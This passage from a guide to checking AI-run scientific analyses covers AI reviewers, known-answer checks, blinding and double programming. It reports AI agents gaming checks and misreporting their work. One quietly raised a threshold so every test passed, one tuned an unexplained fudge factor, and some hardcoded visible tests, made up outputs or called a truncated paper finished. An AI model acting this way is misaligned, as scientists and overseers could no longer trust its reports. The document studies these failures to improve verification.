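2. For each piece, the model lists possible errors, with the full solution still in view. This step aims to miss nothing, so it also produces many false alarms.
3. A validator, which is another use of a language model, takes one proposed error at a time. It decides whether the error is real and, if so, whether it invalidates the solution or is minor. It repeats this judgment 16 times, and the share of "invalidates" verdicts becomes the error's score.
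4. The solution gets the score of its worst proposed error, because one fatal error is enough. OSVerify rejects the solution if that score reaches a threshold, which is set using known valid solutions so that the share rejected stays within the cap. Experts read everything that passes.

The design relies on a specific alleged error being easier to judge than a whole solution. On research-level problems, the same model scored 0.90 at judging alleged errors and 0.68 at judging whole solutions, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

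The table shows the share of invalid solutions that each method rejected with gpt-oss-120b under a 5% cap. In the voting method, the model judges the whole solution 16 times.

| Test | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with a specially trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (competition problems) | 38% | 70% | 90% |
| Hard2Verify (competition-level problems) | 69% | 85% | 83% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research problems) | 36% | 58% | 62% |

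In tests, all of them in mathematics, OSVerify left experts with an average of 46% fewer invalid solutions to read than voting did, or 57% fewer with the trained validator. Nie and colleagues used weak models to imitate problems that are too hard for the AI, so current models would probably reject more. But they chose the thresholds on the same solutions they used for the test. A laboratory has to set its threshold in advance, so it will probably get somewhat worse results.

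With stronger models, OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints that Nie and colleagues gave it. Experts confirmed the mistakes, though the main conclusions still held after correction. OSVerify also found a mistake in a draft proof of a conjecture that had been open for over 50 years. Human readers had missed it, as had other AI models in 12 rounds of review.

How much expert time such a filter saves depends on how many of the results are correct. This example uses the 70% rejection rate from the table and assumes that OSVerify wrongly rejects 5% of valid results. Experts would then read about 33 of every 100 results if only 5 are valid, but about 88 if 90 are valid, as in the earlier example of a laboratory's analyses.

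To save much time in the second case, the expert must instead read only the rejected results. There would be about 12 of them, 7 with real errors. The laboratory would accept the other 88 unread, and 3 of those would be wrong. For analyses that are usually right, the view therefore depends on trusting the results the AI reviewer passes, so the reviewer's detection rate matters a great deal.

### What AI reviewers find when the errors are known

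In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in 10 published psychology papers and gave the papers to general AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors, while the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. All the systems together caught 93. Running the same model three times caught no additional errors, so the gain came from using different systems, which miss partly different errors.

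The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the details of the preregistration (a study plan published in advance) and the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. A careful reviewer would ask about unreported measures, but none of the systems did. Omissions also matter in AI-run analyses. The agent that lost a year of data when joining two tables made no false statement for a reviewer to notice, although a reviewer with the files could have counted the rows.

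GPT-5.5 cost about 30 cents per paper, or 4 cents per planted error caught, excluding the time an expert needs to go through its comments. It made 512 comments on the ten papers. Nobody checked whether the comments that matched no planted error identified real problems in the original papers.

The study by Kim and colleagues gives a rough idea of the missing figure for expert time. Their scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms, or about nine and a half minutes each. At that pace, an expert would need about eight hours to check the 51 comments that GPT-5.5 made on an average paper. The scientists rated each criticism on up to three scales, so someone who only wanted to discard the bad ones could go faster. Pooling comments from several systems would add to the work, because the eleven systems that Litvak lists made 3,641 comments in total, including duplicates.

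Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, measured both how many errors AI reviewers caught and how often they raised false alarms. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and also ran the reviewers on unaltered copies. The highest detection rate was 71% in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the comments on unaltered papers were clearly false. The leading systems were much less reliable on mathematics, where 30% of their comments were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of their general comments.

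These false-alarm rates are encouraging, but they were measured using AI models and automated checks to classify comments as false. If these methods make the same mistakes as the AI reviewers, they miss some false comments, and the true rates are higher.

In the same study, results depended heavily on the setup. With a one-sentence request for a referee report, three leading models found between 12% and 61% of the astrophysics errors. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found 29% with the same request, because it only read the paper and replied. With detailed instructions, it wrote and ran 21 Python scripts across the astrophysics papers and found 61%. Scientists who hear that an AI has reviewed an analysis should therefore ask which model was used and whether it ran any checks.

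Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* introduced a benchmark of 91 real errors, serious enough to prompt corrections or retractions, in 83 published papers. The best model at the time found only about a fifth of them. Models have improved a lot since, so it is hard to say how much of the gap between this result and those on planted errors comes from the kind of error.

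### Bugs in student code

Of these studies, *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (Lee, Szegda and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to checking an AI-run analysis, because the reviewers had the code as well as the report. It used 72 student projects from a graduate course on time-series data at the University of Michigan. In each project, students fitted a model of a hidden process, such as the spread of a disease, to data collected over time. About five classmates had reviewed each project, and the instructor had checked their reviews and added comments. Lee and colleagues then had four agents review the same projects, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but with different instructions.

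The agents found silent errors that the human reviewers had not raised. In one disease model, people were supposed to lose their immunity at a rate that depended on how many had recovered, but the code used the number currently infected. All four agents noticed this. In another project, the students added immigration to their model but never rebuilt the program, so they almost certainly ran the old model both times when they compared results with and without immigration. Only the agent without special instructions caught this, and Lee and colleagues confirmed it by inspecting the code.

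Each agent independently raised only about a third of the issues the human reviewers raised, and all four missed 271 of them. More than half of these concerned the interpretation of the statistics or the logic of the argument. For example, when many values of a parameter fit the data equally well, the human reviewers recognized that the data could not determine its value, while the agents tended to attribute this to a failed fit. Agents could also find a bug but propose a wrong fix, as one did with the immunity error.

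The agent without special instructions reported six or seven major problems per project that no human had raised. Lee and colleagues verified only selected cases, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. The human reviewers could open the code but typically did not read it, so part of the agents' advantage came from reading the code.

The results suggest having an AI reviewer check whether the code does what the scientist asked, and having an expert judge whether that was the right analysis and what the result means. The AI would then do much of the tedious work, and the expert would still look at every important analysis but spend less time on it.

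An AI reviewer would need the code and data to check an analysis properly. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) reports that an assessment of 135 AI-written papers found integrity defects in 114, and says the result highlights the limits of checking only the final manuscript.

### What false alarms cost

In November 2026, a widely shared post on X announced that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. The post mentioned an audit of 50,000 papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) points out that most of these got only a shallow screening for things like plagiarism and chatbot text, and that this screening found very little. The 872 errors came from 659 papers that the AI examined in more depth.

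Durrett, a computer scientist who works with astronomers, asked his colleague Paul Torrey, an astrophysicist, to look at a few of the alleged errors in papers Torrey knew. The first concerned a 2015 paper on how the mass of galaxies relates to the heavier elements they contain. According to the audit, the paper's simulations matched observations only because the paper mixed calibrations, the formulas that convert measured light into chemical content. Torrey thought the claim of a match was perhaps generous, but it was supported by evidence and was not an error. The AI's correction overemphasized one calibration that astronomers generally avoid. Torrey had little reason to protect the paper, since he is an author of another that criticizes its claim.

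Durrett concludes that people ended up spending their time on the AI's errors instead of the AI working on theirs. But Torrey checked only a few cases, and chose them because he knew the papers, so the share of the 872 that is false is unknown. Some could be real and worth correcting. Experts recognized the bad ones quickly, but at nine and a half minutes each, checking all 872 would still take 138 hours, or more than three weeks of full-time work.

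Other automated checks also raise false alarms. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026), physicists re-examined answers that benchmarks had marked wrong. In most of the cases they audited, the question, the official solution or the grading was at fault. Even real errors take time to confirm. Newsroom America reported in November 2026 that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had temporarily stopped accepting error reports for his books because readers with AI could produce them faster than he could check them.

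Results are much better when one person both runs the AI and checks what it finds. Castillo-Ramirez (2026) checked a few dozen mathematics papers this way for *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* The AI flagged a mistake in five, and all five mistakes were real. This is a small sample. Even if a third of such flags were false, all five would be right about one time in eight. Castillo-Ramirez chose papers in areas he knew, including one of his own, and confirmed each flag before publishing anything.

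Authors can do the same with their drafts, and many mathematicians apparently now do. Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) reports an AI search for counterexamples to the claims in 793 preprints. The search found some problem, often trivial, in 64% of those posted before August 2026 and in 39% of those posted in August and September. The share with major problems fell from 6% to 1.5%, though the second figure represents only two papers. AI checks before posting are a plausible cause, but the comparison can't rule out others.

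An author can dismiss a false alarm quickly because they remember why they made each choice. In an AI-run analysis, the agent made many of the choices and the scientist may never have read the code, so each flag could take longer to check than in these examples from mathematics.

### Why mathematics is easier

Mathematicians can also settle disputed flags more easily, because anyone who doubts a counterexample can work it through, and a proof checker such as Lean can verify whether a formal proof is correct.

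OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts on October 6, 2026, and withdrew three of them the next day over a single sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. A complete formal proof could not have contained that error, because a proof checker would have rejected the step. The Xena Project, which works on computer-checked mathematics, reported in November that about 45% of the 722 manuscripts came with code that a proof checker can verify. For the rest, readers still depend on human or AI reviewers.

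No program can verify a whole data analysis the way Lean verifies a proof, but programs can verify parts of one. Skepthical, the reviewer that Zubeldia and colleagues built, uses computer algebra to check equations and units, and runs Python to check whether a paper's numbers agree with one another. A similar reviewer could count the rows before and after a join, or confirm that a table contains the number of nuclei reported. An expert doesn't need to repeat such checks once the programs are known to work.

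An AI reviewer can only offer an opinion on judgment calls, such as the choice of a threshold or a calibration, and someone who knows the field has to decide whether it is right. In the dispute over the 2015 galaxy paper, Torrey could reject the AI reviewer's criticism because he knew which calibrations astronomers trust. A second AI reviewer might have agreed with the first, since Kim and colleagues found that two AI reviewers raised the same points more often than two humans did (21% against 3%).

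## What checks against known answers can and cannot show

A known-answer check is less open to dispute than an AI reviewer's criticism because the analysis can be compared with a correct result. Even with new measurements, a biologist can often create a known answer by adding an artificial effect to the data and checking whether the analysis finds it.

Six checks of this kind are common, and each can miss certain errors.

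| Check | What should happen | An error that can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Published value | The analysis reproduces an accepted result | Two mistakes that cancel |
| Limiting case | With a setting at zero or infinity, a simple known answer appears | A mistake that vanishes in that limit |
| Conserved quantity | A total stays fixed, or a share stays between 0 and 1 | A mistake that moves amounts around but keeps the total |
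| Reference code | An established program gives the same output | A mistake at inputs nobody tried |
| Positive control | The analysis finds a planted effect of known size | Failure on real effects that look different |
| Negative control | Shuffled or empty data gives no effect | A method that also misses real effects |

The same idea works on a single step, such as joining two tables small enough to join by hand.

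### Published values and reference code

Gao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics*, had OpenAI's agents rebuild a published simulation study of Higgs bosons at a planned collider. The agents' values for a quantity used in tests of quantum entanglement came within about 2% of the four published values. The team then used the same programs to study which step in reconstructing the particles distorts that quantity most, a question with no published answer. The earlier match supports the code that both studies share, but the new parts needed their own checks.

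A match with a known answer is weak evidence that an analysis is correct when the uncertainties are large. In *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (Moreno, Bright-Thonney et al., 2026), Claude Code analyzed archived collider data, and eight of its nine results fell within two standard deviations of the published values. One of the eight was the strength of a Higgs boson signal, where 1 is the value physicists expect and 0 means no signal. The agent got 1.20 ± 1.13, against a published 1.01 ± 0.41. With those uncertainties, any result from about −1.4 to 3.4, including 0, would have counted as agreement.

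Reference code allows a stricter test, because a scientist can compare it with the new program at as many inputs and intermediate steps as they like. They first have to decide how closely the two must agree. In *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, Mishra-Sharma (2026) had Claude write a program that predicts patterns in the afterglow of the Big Bang. The target was agreement within 0.1% with CLASS, an established program, because CLASS and its main alternative typically agree about that closely. After a few days, Claude's program was within 1% of CLASS on its main outputs, though not under all conditions.

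The reference also has to be independent of the code being tested. *TinyMonOS* (2026), about an operating system written by AI, warns that code that both writes and reads its own data will produce matching results even when it is wrong. The tested program also has to be the one that produces the result. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agent that could submit its code as long as the latest run had not crashed, even if it had tested a different version.

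### Planting a signal

A positive control needs no published answer. This is a short recipe for one:

1. Start with data that contains no real effect, such as simulated noise or a blank sample.
2. Decide how large the planted effects will be, including some near or below the smallest size the analysis should detect. Write down what counts as finding one.
3. Add the effects, and keep the list of sizes and positions where the agent cannot read it.
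4. Run exactly the code that will analyze the real data.
5. Compare what the analysis found with the list. Record the share found at each size, and check whether the measured sizes match the planted ones.
6. Run the code again with nothing planted, and count what it finds.

A check against known answers shows little if the test cases are too easy. In *Agentic AI for Gravitational Wave Data Analysis* (Inguglia, 2026), two agents each added 100 simulated signals from colliding black holes to simulated detector noise and then searched for them. A signal counted as found if its strength relative to the noise was above 8. In the first run the average was about 299, so both agents found all 100 signals, which showed only that the search could find very strong ones.

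For the second run, Inguglia asked for strengths between 7 and 50. OpenAI's Codex used that range and found 99 of the 100, missing one that came out at 7.97. Claude Code raised the minimum to 8 without mentioning it, which guaranteed that it would find all 100, so its perfect score is weaker evidence than Codex's 99%. Even without that change, a score of 100 out of 100 would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 3%.

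In the spot-counting task, a biologist could paste artificial spots into the cell images. The agent whose thresholds excluded most of the real spots might still find all the artificial ones if they were large, bright and well separated. Its error would show up only if the biologist added dense clusters like the real ones. A positive control therefore depends on someone knowing what the real effect looks like.

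Negative controls test for the opposite mistake, finding something that is not there. *TruthInsightBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents that do open-ended research, lists blank samples, random labels, untreated groups and unrelated objects as ways to measure how often a method makes this mistake. Suppose an analysis finds a difference that is significant at the 5% level, and a scientist reruns it on 200 datasets in which the labels of the treated and untreated samples have been shuffled. About 10 of the shuffled datasets should give a significant difference. A count of 30 or zero would point to a fault. The shuffling has to match how the data arose, for example by keeping cells from the same animal together.

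The tools used to judge an analysis should be checked with controls too. In the study by Moreno and colleagues, one agent wrote its own test of how well a statistical model fitted the data. A mistake in the test made every fit look nearly perfect, and the agent later replaced it with a standard test. Running the original test once on a deliberately bad fit would have exposed the mistake.

### A galaxy-clustering program built in 57 sessions

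*Physics Is All You Need?* gives the most detailed account of an agent writing code that was tested against a reference program. In April 2026, a physicist supervised Claude Code for 57 sessions over 12 working days while it wrote a program of about 2,100 lines that predicts how galaxies cluster. Every function had a test before the agent wrote its code. The physicist also tested the program, which produces nine outputs, against CLASS-PT, an established program for the same calculation.

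The physicist documented 15 problems, and the agent solved ten of them alone. Most of those ten were mistakes in implementing the method, such as an evenly spaced grid instead of a logarithmic one, or incomplete tables of coefficients. For these, tests showed clear differences from the reference, and the agent compared intermediate values to find where the differences began. The physicist helped the agent solve two others more quickly by noticing that results were the wrong size, which tests that compared only the shapes of curves had missed.

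The last three needed the physicist's judgment: redesigning part of the program, rejecting an unexplained correction factor, and finding the right formula to replace it. These counts are approximate because the project's log does not record who proposed each fix, so they rely partly on the physicist's memory.

#### Thirty-three sessions on the wrong design

Sound waves in the early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to lie a certain distance apart, and later movements of matter blurred this pattern. Astronomers infer a galaxy's distance from the stretching of its light, which also depends on the galaxy's own motion toward or away from Earth. In survey data, the blurring therefore depends on direction. Its strength is

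Σ²(μ) = [1 + f(2 + f)μ²]σ_v² + f²μ²(μ² − 1)σ_BAO²,

where μ is the cosine of the angle to the line of sight, f is the rate at which cosmic structure grows, and the two σ² terms set the amount of blurring.

CLASS-PT contains two versions of the calculation, a simple one with equal blurring in all directions and a more complex one in which the blurring varies with μ. The agent found both and copied the simple one, which was a reasonable choice given its test settings. The three outputs that do not involve direction soon passed, but the other six were wrong by 8% to 86%.

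For 33 sessions the agent adjusted coefficients, and each change that improved one output made another worse. No set of coefficients could have worked, because the program's structure could not represent blurring that varies with angle. The physicist told the agent that the structure might be wrong and asked it to reconsider, but the agent defended its design. The agent turned to the second version only when the physicist named angle-dependent blurring as the missing idea. It then rebuilt the calculation in one session, and the errors fell to 1–2% or less.

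Comparison with the reference code had revealed this problem from the start, since six outputs kept failing. But a failed test does not show whether the cause is one wrong number or the whole design. The physicist now suggests that a person should step in after 5 to 10 sessions without steady improvement, which here would have saved about 26 sessions.

#### A factor of 0.27

After the redesign, two outputs were still off by 1–2%. The agent multiplied one correction term by a new factor, α, tried values between 0 and 1, and chose 0.27 because that value brought the largest error across all nine outputs below 1%. Every test passed, and the agent saved the change.

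The physicist's written rules banned "fudge factors", but the agent had treated α as a free parameter in an existing formula. The physicist asked whether its value, 0.27, came from the theory or from the CLASS-PT code. It came from neither. The mismatch arose because one part of the program still applied equal blurring in all directions. Correcting this took three lines of code, after which all nine outputs passed without any tuned number.

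Such a factor can pass a test made at only one value. Suppose the correct answer is x², but a program calculates αx. If the only test is at x = 0.27, setting α to 0.27 gives exactly the right answer. At x = 0.54, the program gives 0.146, half the correct value of 0.292. In the galaxy program, the growth rate f changes with the age of the universe and its assumed contents, so the missing effect changes too, while α stays at 0.27. The program should therefore fail a test that uses a different age or different contents.

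That is a strong argument for testing at several parameter values. The project had included such tests from the beginning, but the physicist caught the factor α through a limiting case. Setting α to zero pushed some errors above 1%, which showed that the factor was compensating for a defect elsewhere. For a while, Mishra-Sharma's agent tested its program at only one set of parameter values and missed bugs as a result.

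This was one project with one physicist, and a current model might recognize the wrong design sooner. But any agent that can adjust numbers until the tests pass can produce another tuned number like α. Asking where each tuned number comes from takes an expert very little time.

### Running controls before seeing the results

In *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap of Distilled Deciders* (October 2026), Shin, Lee and colleagues studied why a small AI player does worse at a shooting game when the game does not pause for its decisions. Agents running on Claude Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models wrote the experiment and analysis scripts. The researchers ran every analysis script on positive and negative controls before using it on the experiment's results.

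Another check tested whether the main measure, the share of shots that hit, separated good play from bad. Over 200 runs, a scripted expert player hit 99.7% of its shots. A version that fired with poor aim hit 31.9%, and one with a half-second delay hit nothing.

Shin and colleagues report two errors that the project's checks caught. The first was in a statistic on how often the AI player agreed with the scripted expert, which included decisions made after the player had run out of ammunition, when firing makes no difference. Agreement was 69.7% in a small pilot that included those decisions, and 88.8% in a later count that excluded them and covered many more games. In the second, an agent asked to typeset the paper cut it from 7,545 words to about 1,100 and reported that it had finished. Word counts exposed the second error, but it is unclear which check found the first, so the project gives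 little evidence of how much the controls themselves catch.

A different check had a clearer benefit. The team had a program for replaying recorded games with the same delays imposed on different players. The program passed its own self-test. The researchers then used it to replay 150 recorded games with the original players and delays, having decided in advance that at least 90% had to match the recordings exactly in shots, hits and kills. None matched, and 124 of the replays had more kills than shots, which never happened in the recordings.

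The self-test missed the error because it compared the replay with another program that used the same wrong rule for what happens while a player is deciding. Shin and colleagues did not use the results as evidence, and later built a replacement that passed a similar check on new games. A check against known answers is reliable only if those answers are correct, and in this case real recordings revealed an error in them.

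### When the agent can see the answer

Passing a test shows only that the results match the known answers on the cases tested. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) looked at 229 bug fixes that were written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much older model, and had passed a set of AI-written tests. Fifty of the fixes (22%) failed a separate set of hidden tests.

The gap can be much larger when an agent works toward tests it can see. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a study of software rather than science, coding agents had to build or improve other agents and could see only some of the test cases. Eleven of the runs that started from scratch scored at least 90 on the visible cases but averaged 9.9 on the hidden ones. In one of these runs, the agent had written its two visible cases into the program. When agents had to improve or edit an existing agent, they fitted their work to the visible cases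 in 27 of 58 runs.

The usual remedy is to withhold some test cases and run them after the agent has finished. The agent should not do its own scoring either. Islam, Wadekar and Zhou (2026), in *gwBenchmarks*, tested agents on problems in gravitational-wave astronomy and kept the scoring program outside the folders the agents could change. Two agents evaluated their models on only 20 and 64 samples instead of the full set. Others replaced the required error measure with a simpler one, and some made up their outputs.

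An agent that learns nothing from a failed test cannot fix its work, so some feedback may be necessary. In *Building to the Test* (2026), where agents had to copy the behavior of an existing program, some saw the names of the hidden tests they had failed but not the test code. Even with such limited feedback, the hidden cases become more like visible ones each time an agent revises its work in response to a result, so a scientist should reserve a few hidden cases for a single final run.

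Answers can also leak by accident. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) tested agents on finding values in technical datasheets. Late in the project, a code review found that the agents' instructions included the correct value, the text it came from and the margin of error the scoring would accept.

Published answers are harder to withhold because a model may remember them from training. *ReplicationBench* (2025), which asks agents to reproduce astrophysics papers, tested for this by having models guess the answers without running code. They got fewer than 9% right, so memory explained little of their performance, though newer models may remember more.

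A scientist can also change the data so that the correct answer differs from the published one. In *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference*, Chou, Alexandre and colleagues (2026) used a famous dataset on a job-training program that raised yearly earnings by $1,794. They resampled the data, renamed the columns and shifted the trained workers' earnings by known amounts, which changed the true effect. A model reciting the published figure would give the same estimate every time, while a perfect analysis would give an estimate that changed by a dollar for each dollar of shift. Claude Sonnet 4.6's estimates changed by about 80 cents per dollar, so it was using the data.

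This method turns a published answer that the agent may know into a new one that only the scientist knows. The agent therefore cannot recite the answer, and the method is useful well beyond this dataset. The agent's estimates can still be inaccurate. Even with a full set of statistical tools and instructions, the typical error was 19% with one comparison group and 52% with another.

### Blinded analysis

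New research has no known answer to withhold, but an agent or a scientist may still bias the analysis toward the result they expect, by adjusting it while the result looks odd and stopping when it looks right. Blinding prevents this by hiding the real result until they have finalized the method.

Moreno and colleagues adapted the procedure that large physics experiments use. The agent first developed its analysis on simulated data and had to show that the analysis could recover planted signals. It then ran the analysis on a random 10% of the real data from the region where the signal would appear. At that point the system stopped and gave a person a summary and a seven-item checklist. The agent could analyze all the data only after the person approved. Each analysis took roughly 10 hours, including waiting time, and needed no human input before this approval.

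Blinding works only if the agent cannot see the hidden data or answers early. Moreno and colleagues told their agents never to open the hidden data before approval. Gao and colleagues told theirs not to use the published values, and finalized the analysis before comparing its results with those values. They do not call their study blinded, because nothing stopped the agents from looking the values up. Storing the hidden data or answers where the agent cannot access them is safer.

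People also need a rule for changes made to an analysis after its result is known. In the Higgs analysis, the agent's first fit to the full data gave a signal strength of 0.34 ± 1.20. The agent then changed how it estimated the largest background, and the result moved to 1.20 ± 1.13, closer to the expected value of 1. The change was reasonable because it replaced an arbitrary assumption with a measurement from the data. But the agent already had that measurement when it ran the first fit, and used it only after seeing the low result.

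The first value differed from 1 by much less than its uncertainty, so it was not evidence of a mistake. Nobody can know whether the agent would have revisited the background if the first fit had given 1.2. Moreno and colleagues report both values and the reason for the change, so readers can judge whether it was justified. A laboratory that uses blinding should require the same information for every change made after unblinding.

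## Whether a second implementation catches shared mistakes

When an analysis has no known answer, a laboratory can have it written twice and compare the results. Drug companies do this routinely in clinical trials and call it double programming. The comparison reveals a mistake only if the two versions give different results, so its value depends on how often both are wrong in the same way.

### Double programming in clinical trials

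Programmers turn a trial's raw records, such as doses, visits and laboratory values, into the datasets and tables that regulators read. A written specification defines each derived value. For example, it may define the start of a patient's treatment as the earliest recorded dose date. One programmer writes the official code, and another writes a separate version from the specification without seeing that code. They compare the two outputs value by value and trace each difference to a mistake or an unclear instruction.

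Finnemeyer and Phares, reporting for an industry working group in *Next Generation QC Workflow Optimization*, write that most regulators ask for accurate, traceable and reproducible results without prescribing a second implementation. Companies often choose to write one because they consider it better than reading the code. *Eliminating QC Programming Duplication Through Claude AI-Assisted Independent Code Generation* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) cites an estimate that this kind of checking takes 30–50% of all programming effort.

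The two programmers are also less independent than they look, because the second usually checks their work against the official output. Finnemeyer and Phares warn that the second programmer can end up adjusting the code until it matches that output, even where the output is wrong.

Double programming cannot catch an error in the specification. Suppose a specification for the spot-counting task required a spot to fill at least 12 voxels. Two programmers could follow it perfectly and still miss the dense clusters. Their results would match, so nobody would look further. Their results would also match if both misread an unclear sentence in the same way.

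Shared mistakes are a bigger concern when AI also writes the specification. *ClinAgent* (Yan, 2026) compared AI-written specifications with those experts had released for a real heart-disease trial. The AI got 72.1% of the derivations right overall, but its accuracy ranged from more than 96% in simple datasets to less than 55% in complex ones. Two programs that followed such a specification perfectly would agree on many wrong values, so an expert has to review the specification before anyone writes code.

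### Using AI for one or both versions

| Who writes the two versions | What they are likely to share |
|---|---|
| An agent, then a person as a check | The specification |
| A person, then an agent as a check | The specification |
| Two agents running on one model | The specification and that model's misunderstandings |
| Two agents running on different models | The specification and any misunderstandings common to both models |

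A person who rewrites an agent's whole analysis uses up much of the time the agent was supposed to save. So for most AI-run analyses, the realistic choice is between using one model and using two.

The agent writing the check should not see the original agent's work. Reed, Daly and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics*, advise giving verification to agents that have not seen the original agent's reasoning, which can be biased. They also recommend using a different model, but they have not measured how much either precaution helps.

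Some systems show the checker the whole analysis. *Large Language Models for Structured Clinical Data Analysis* (2026) describes a system in which a model from another company receives the question, the database query, the result and the draft answer. The checker can accept the answer, ask for one repair or decline to answer. This takes less work than writing the analysis again, but it is a review rather than a second implementation, so the checker may accept an assumption it would not have made when starting from scratch.

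### What agreement is worth

Suppose each version is wrong 5% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are wrong 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. But the same parts of a problem are often hard for everyone, so failures tend to coincide. The correlation ρ measures this: it is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if the versions always fail together. When both versions have the same error rate p, the chance that both are wrong is

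p² + ρp(1 − p).

With a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.0025 + 0.5 × 0.0475, or about 2.6%. That is ten times the figure for independent failures.

| Correlation | Both wrong | Chance that one version is wrong if the other is | Exactly one wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 5% | 9.5% |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 24% | 7.6% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 53% | 4.8% |
| 1 | 5% | 100% | 0% |

An error escapes only if both versions give the same wrong answer. If two wrong versions match 60% of the time, the escaped errors at a correlation of 0.5 fall from 2.6% to 1.6%. How often they match depends on what the laboratory compares. Two unrelated mistakes will rarely produce the same average to four decimal places, but if the laboratory compares only whether a drug worked, two wrong answers always match. Comparing detailed results, including intermediate ones such as row counts, is therefore better than comparing conclusions.

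A low rate of disagreement does not prove accuracy. Two versions would disagree on 4.8% of analyses if each were wrong 5% of the time with a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, or if each were wrong 2.4% of the time and their errors were independent. Both versions would be wrong in 2.6% of analyses in the first case, but in only 0.06% in the second.

### The missile-warning experiment

The doubt about independence goes back to a 1986 paper by Knight and Leveson, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Engineers had proposed testing safety-critical software by writing it twice and assuming the output was correct whenever the two versions agreed, so that they wouldn't have to work out the right answer for every test.

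Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program, from the same specification, to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and then all 27 ran on a million more. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight failed. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would predict only about 126 tests with more than one failure.

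About half the faults appeared in more than one program, and programmers at different universities made the same mistakes. For example, several students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when a computer rounds numbers. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for the shared faults, since an earlier experiment had already helped to correct it.

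Still, programs with the same fault often gave different outputs. The cosine mistake made each of four programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made two or more of them fail on the same test only eight times. Although the experiment shows that multiplying the error rates together is far too optimistic, comparing any two of these four programs over many tests would probably have exposed the fault.

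In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents, using the original specification. They tried 69 combinations of agent system, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests. Of these, 27 passed all of the million further tests. Two or more programs failed on 429 tests, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

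Most of the faulty programs made the same geometry mistake. They had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but they calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is much larger than necessary when the points form a long, flat triangle. Both programs were faulty in 210 pairs, and in 121 of those pairs they failed exactly the same tests. The share was 65% when both programs came from the same agent system and 55% when they came from different systems, so changing the system helped only a little.

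Based on these figures, comparing a randomly chosen faulty program with another of the 48 on the million tests would reveal a difference about three times in four. The rate is this high in large part because the second program would often have no known faults, as was true of over half of the 48. These included all the programs written with OpenAI's Codex, so comparison with any Codex program would have exposed the geometry mistake.

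### How many mistakes language models share

Later measurements also show that models share errors, but most come from programming puzzles and multiple-choice questions rather than scientific analyses. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming problems, with three programs voting on each output. Voting achieved 27% of the reliability improvement that independent failures would have allowed when all three programs came from one model, and 44% when they came from more than one.

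Asking a model for an unconventional solution barely helped. Failures overlapped even more on unusual inputs, such as the largest or smallest values allowed, where a scientist is also most likely to need a second opinion. Many of the models were small or old, so the failure rates themselves are out of date.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much independent information a panel of models provides. Nine models from seven companies read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. The number of independent votes that n such models are worth is

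n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

which for nine models gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. By the same formula, two models are worth 1.4 votes, and no number of models with this correlation would be worth more than 2.6.

The majority vote of Kohli's nine-model panel was right 72.0% of the time, practically the same as its best member at 71.8%. In double programming, however, a person investigates disagreements instead of settling them by vote. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 items, and 29 of those answers were wrong. If a person had correctly settled every disagreement, only those 29 errors would have remained, compared with 282 from the best model alone. But that person would have had to examine the other 681 items, more than two-thirds of the total.

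*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* shows the same pattern in legal questions. A vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, so most of the vote's errors were on questions that some model had answered correctly.

When two models are both wrong, they also tend to choose the same wrong answer. In the legal test they did so 87% of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found a rate of 60% on a large collection of multiple-choice tests, where random guessing would give 33%. These rates probably overstate the problem for data analysis, because two wrong answers match much more easily when there are only a few options than when each answer is a long list of numbers calculated by a program.

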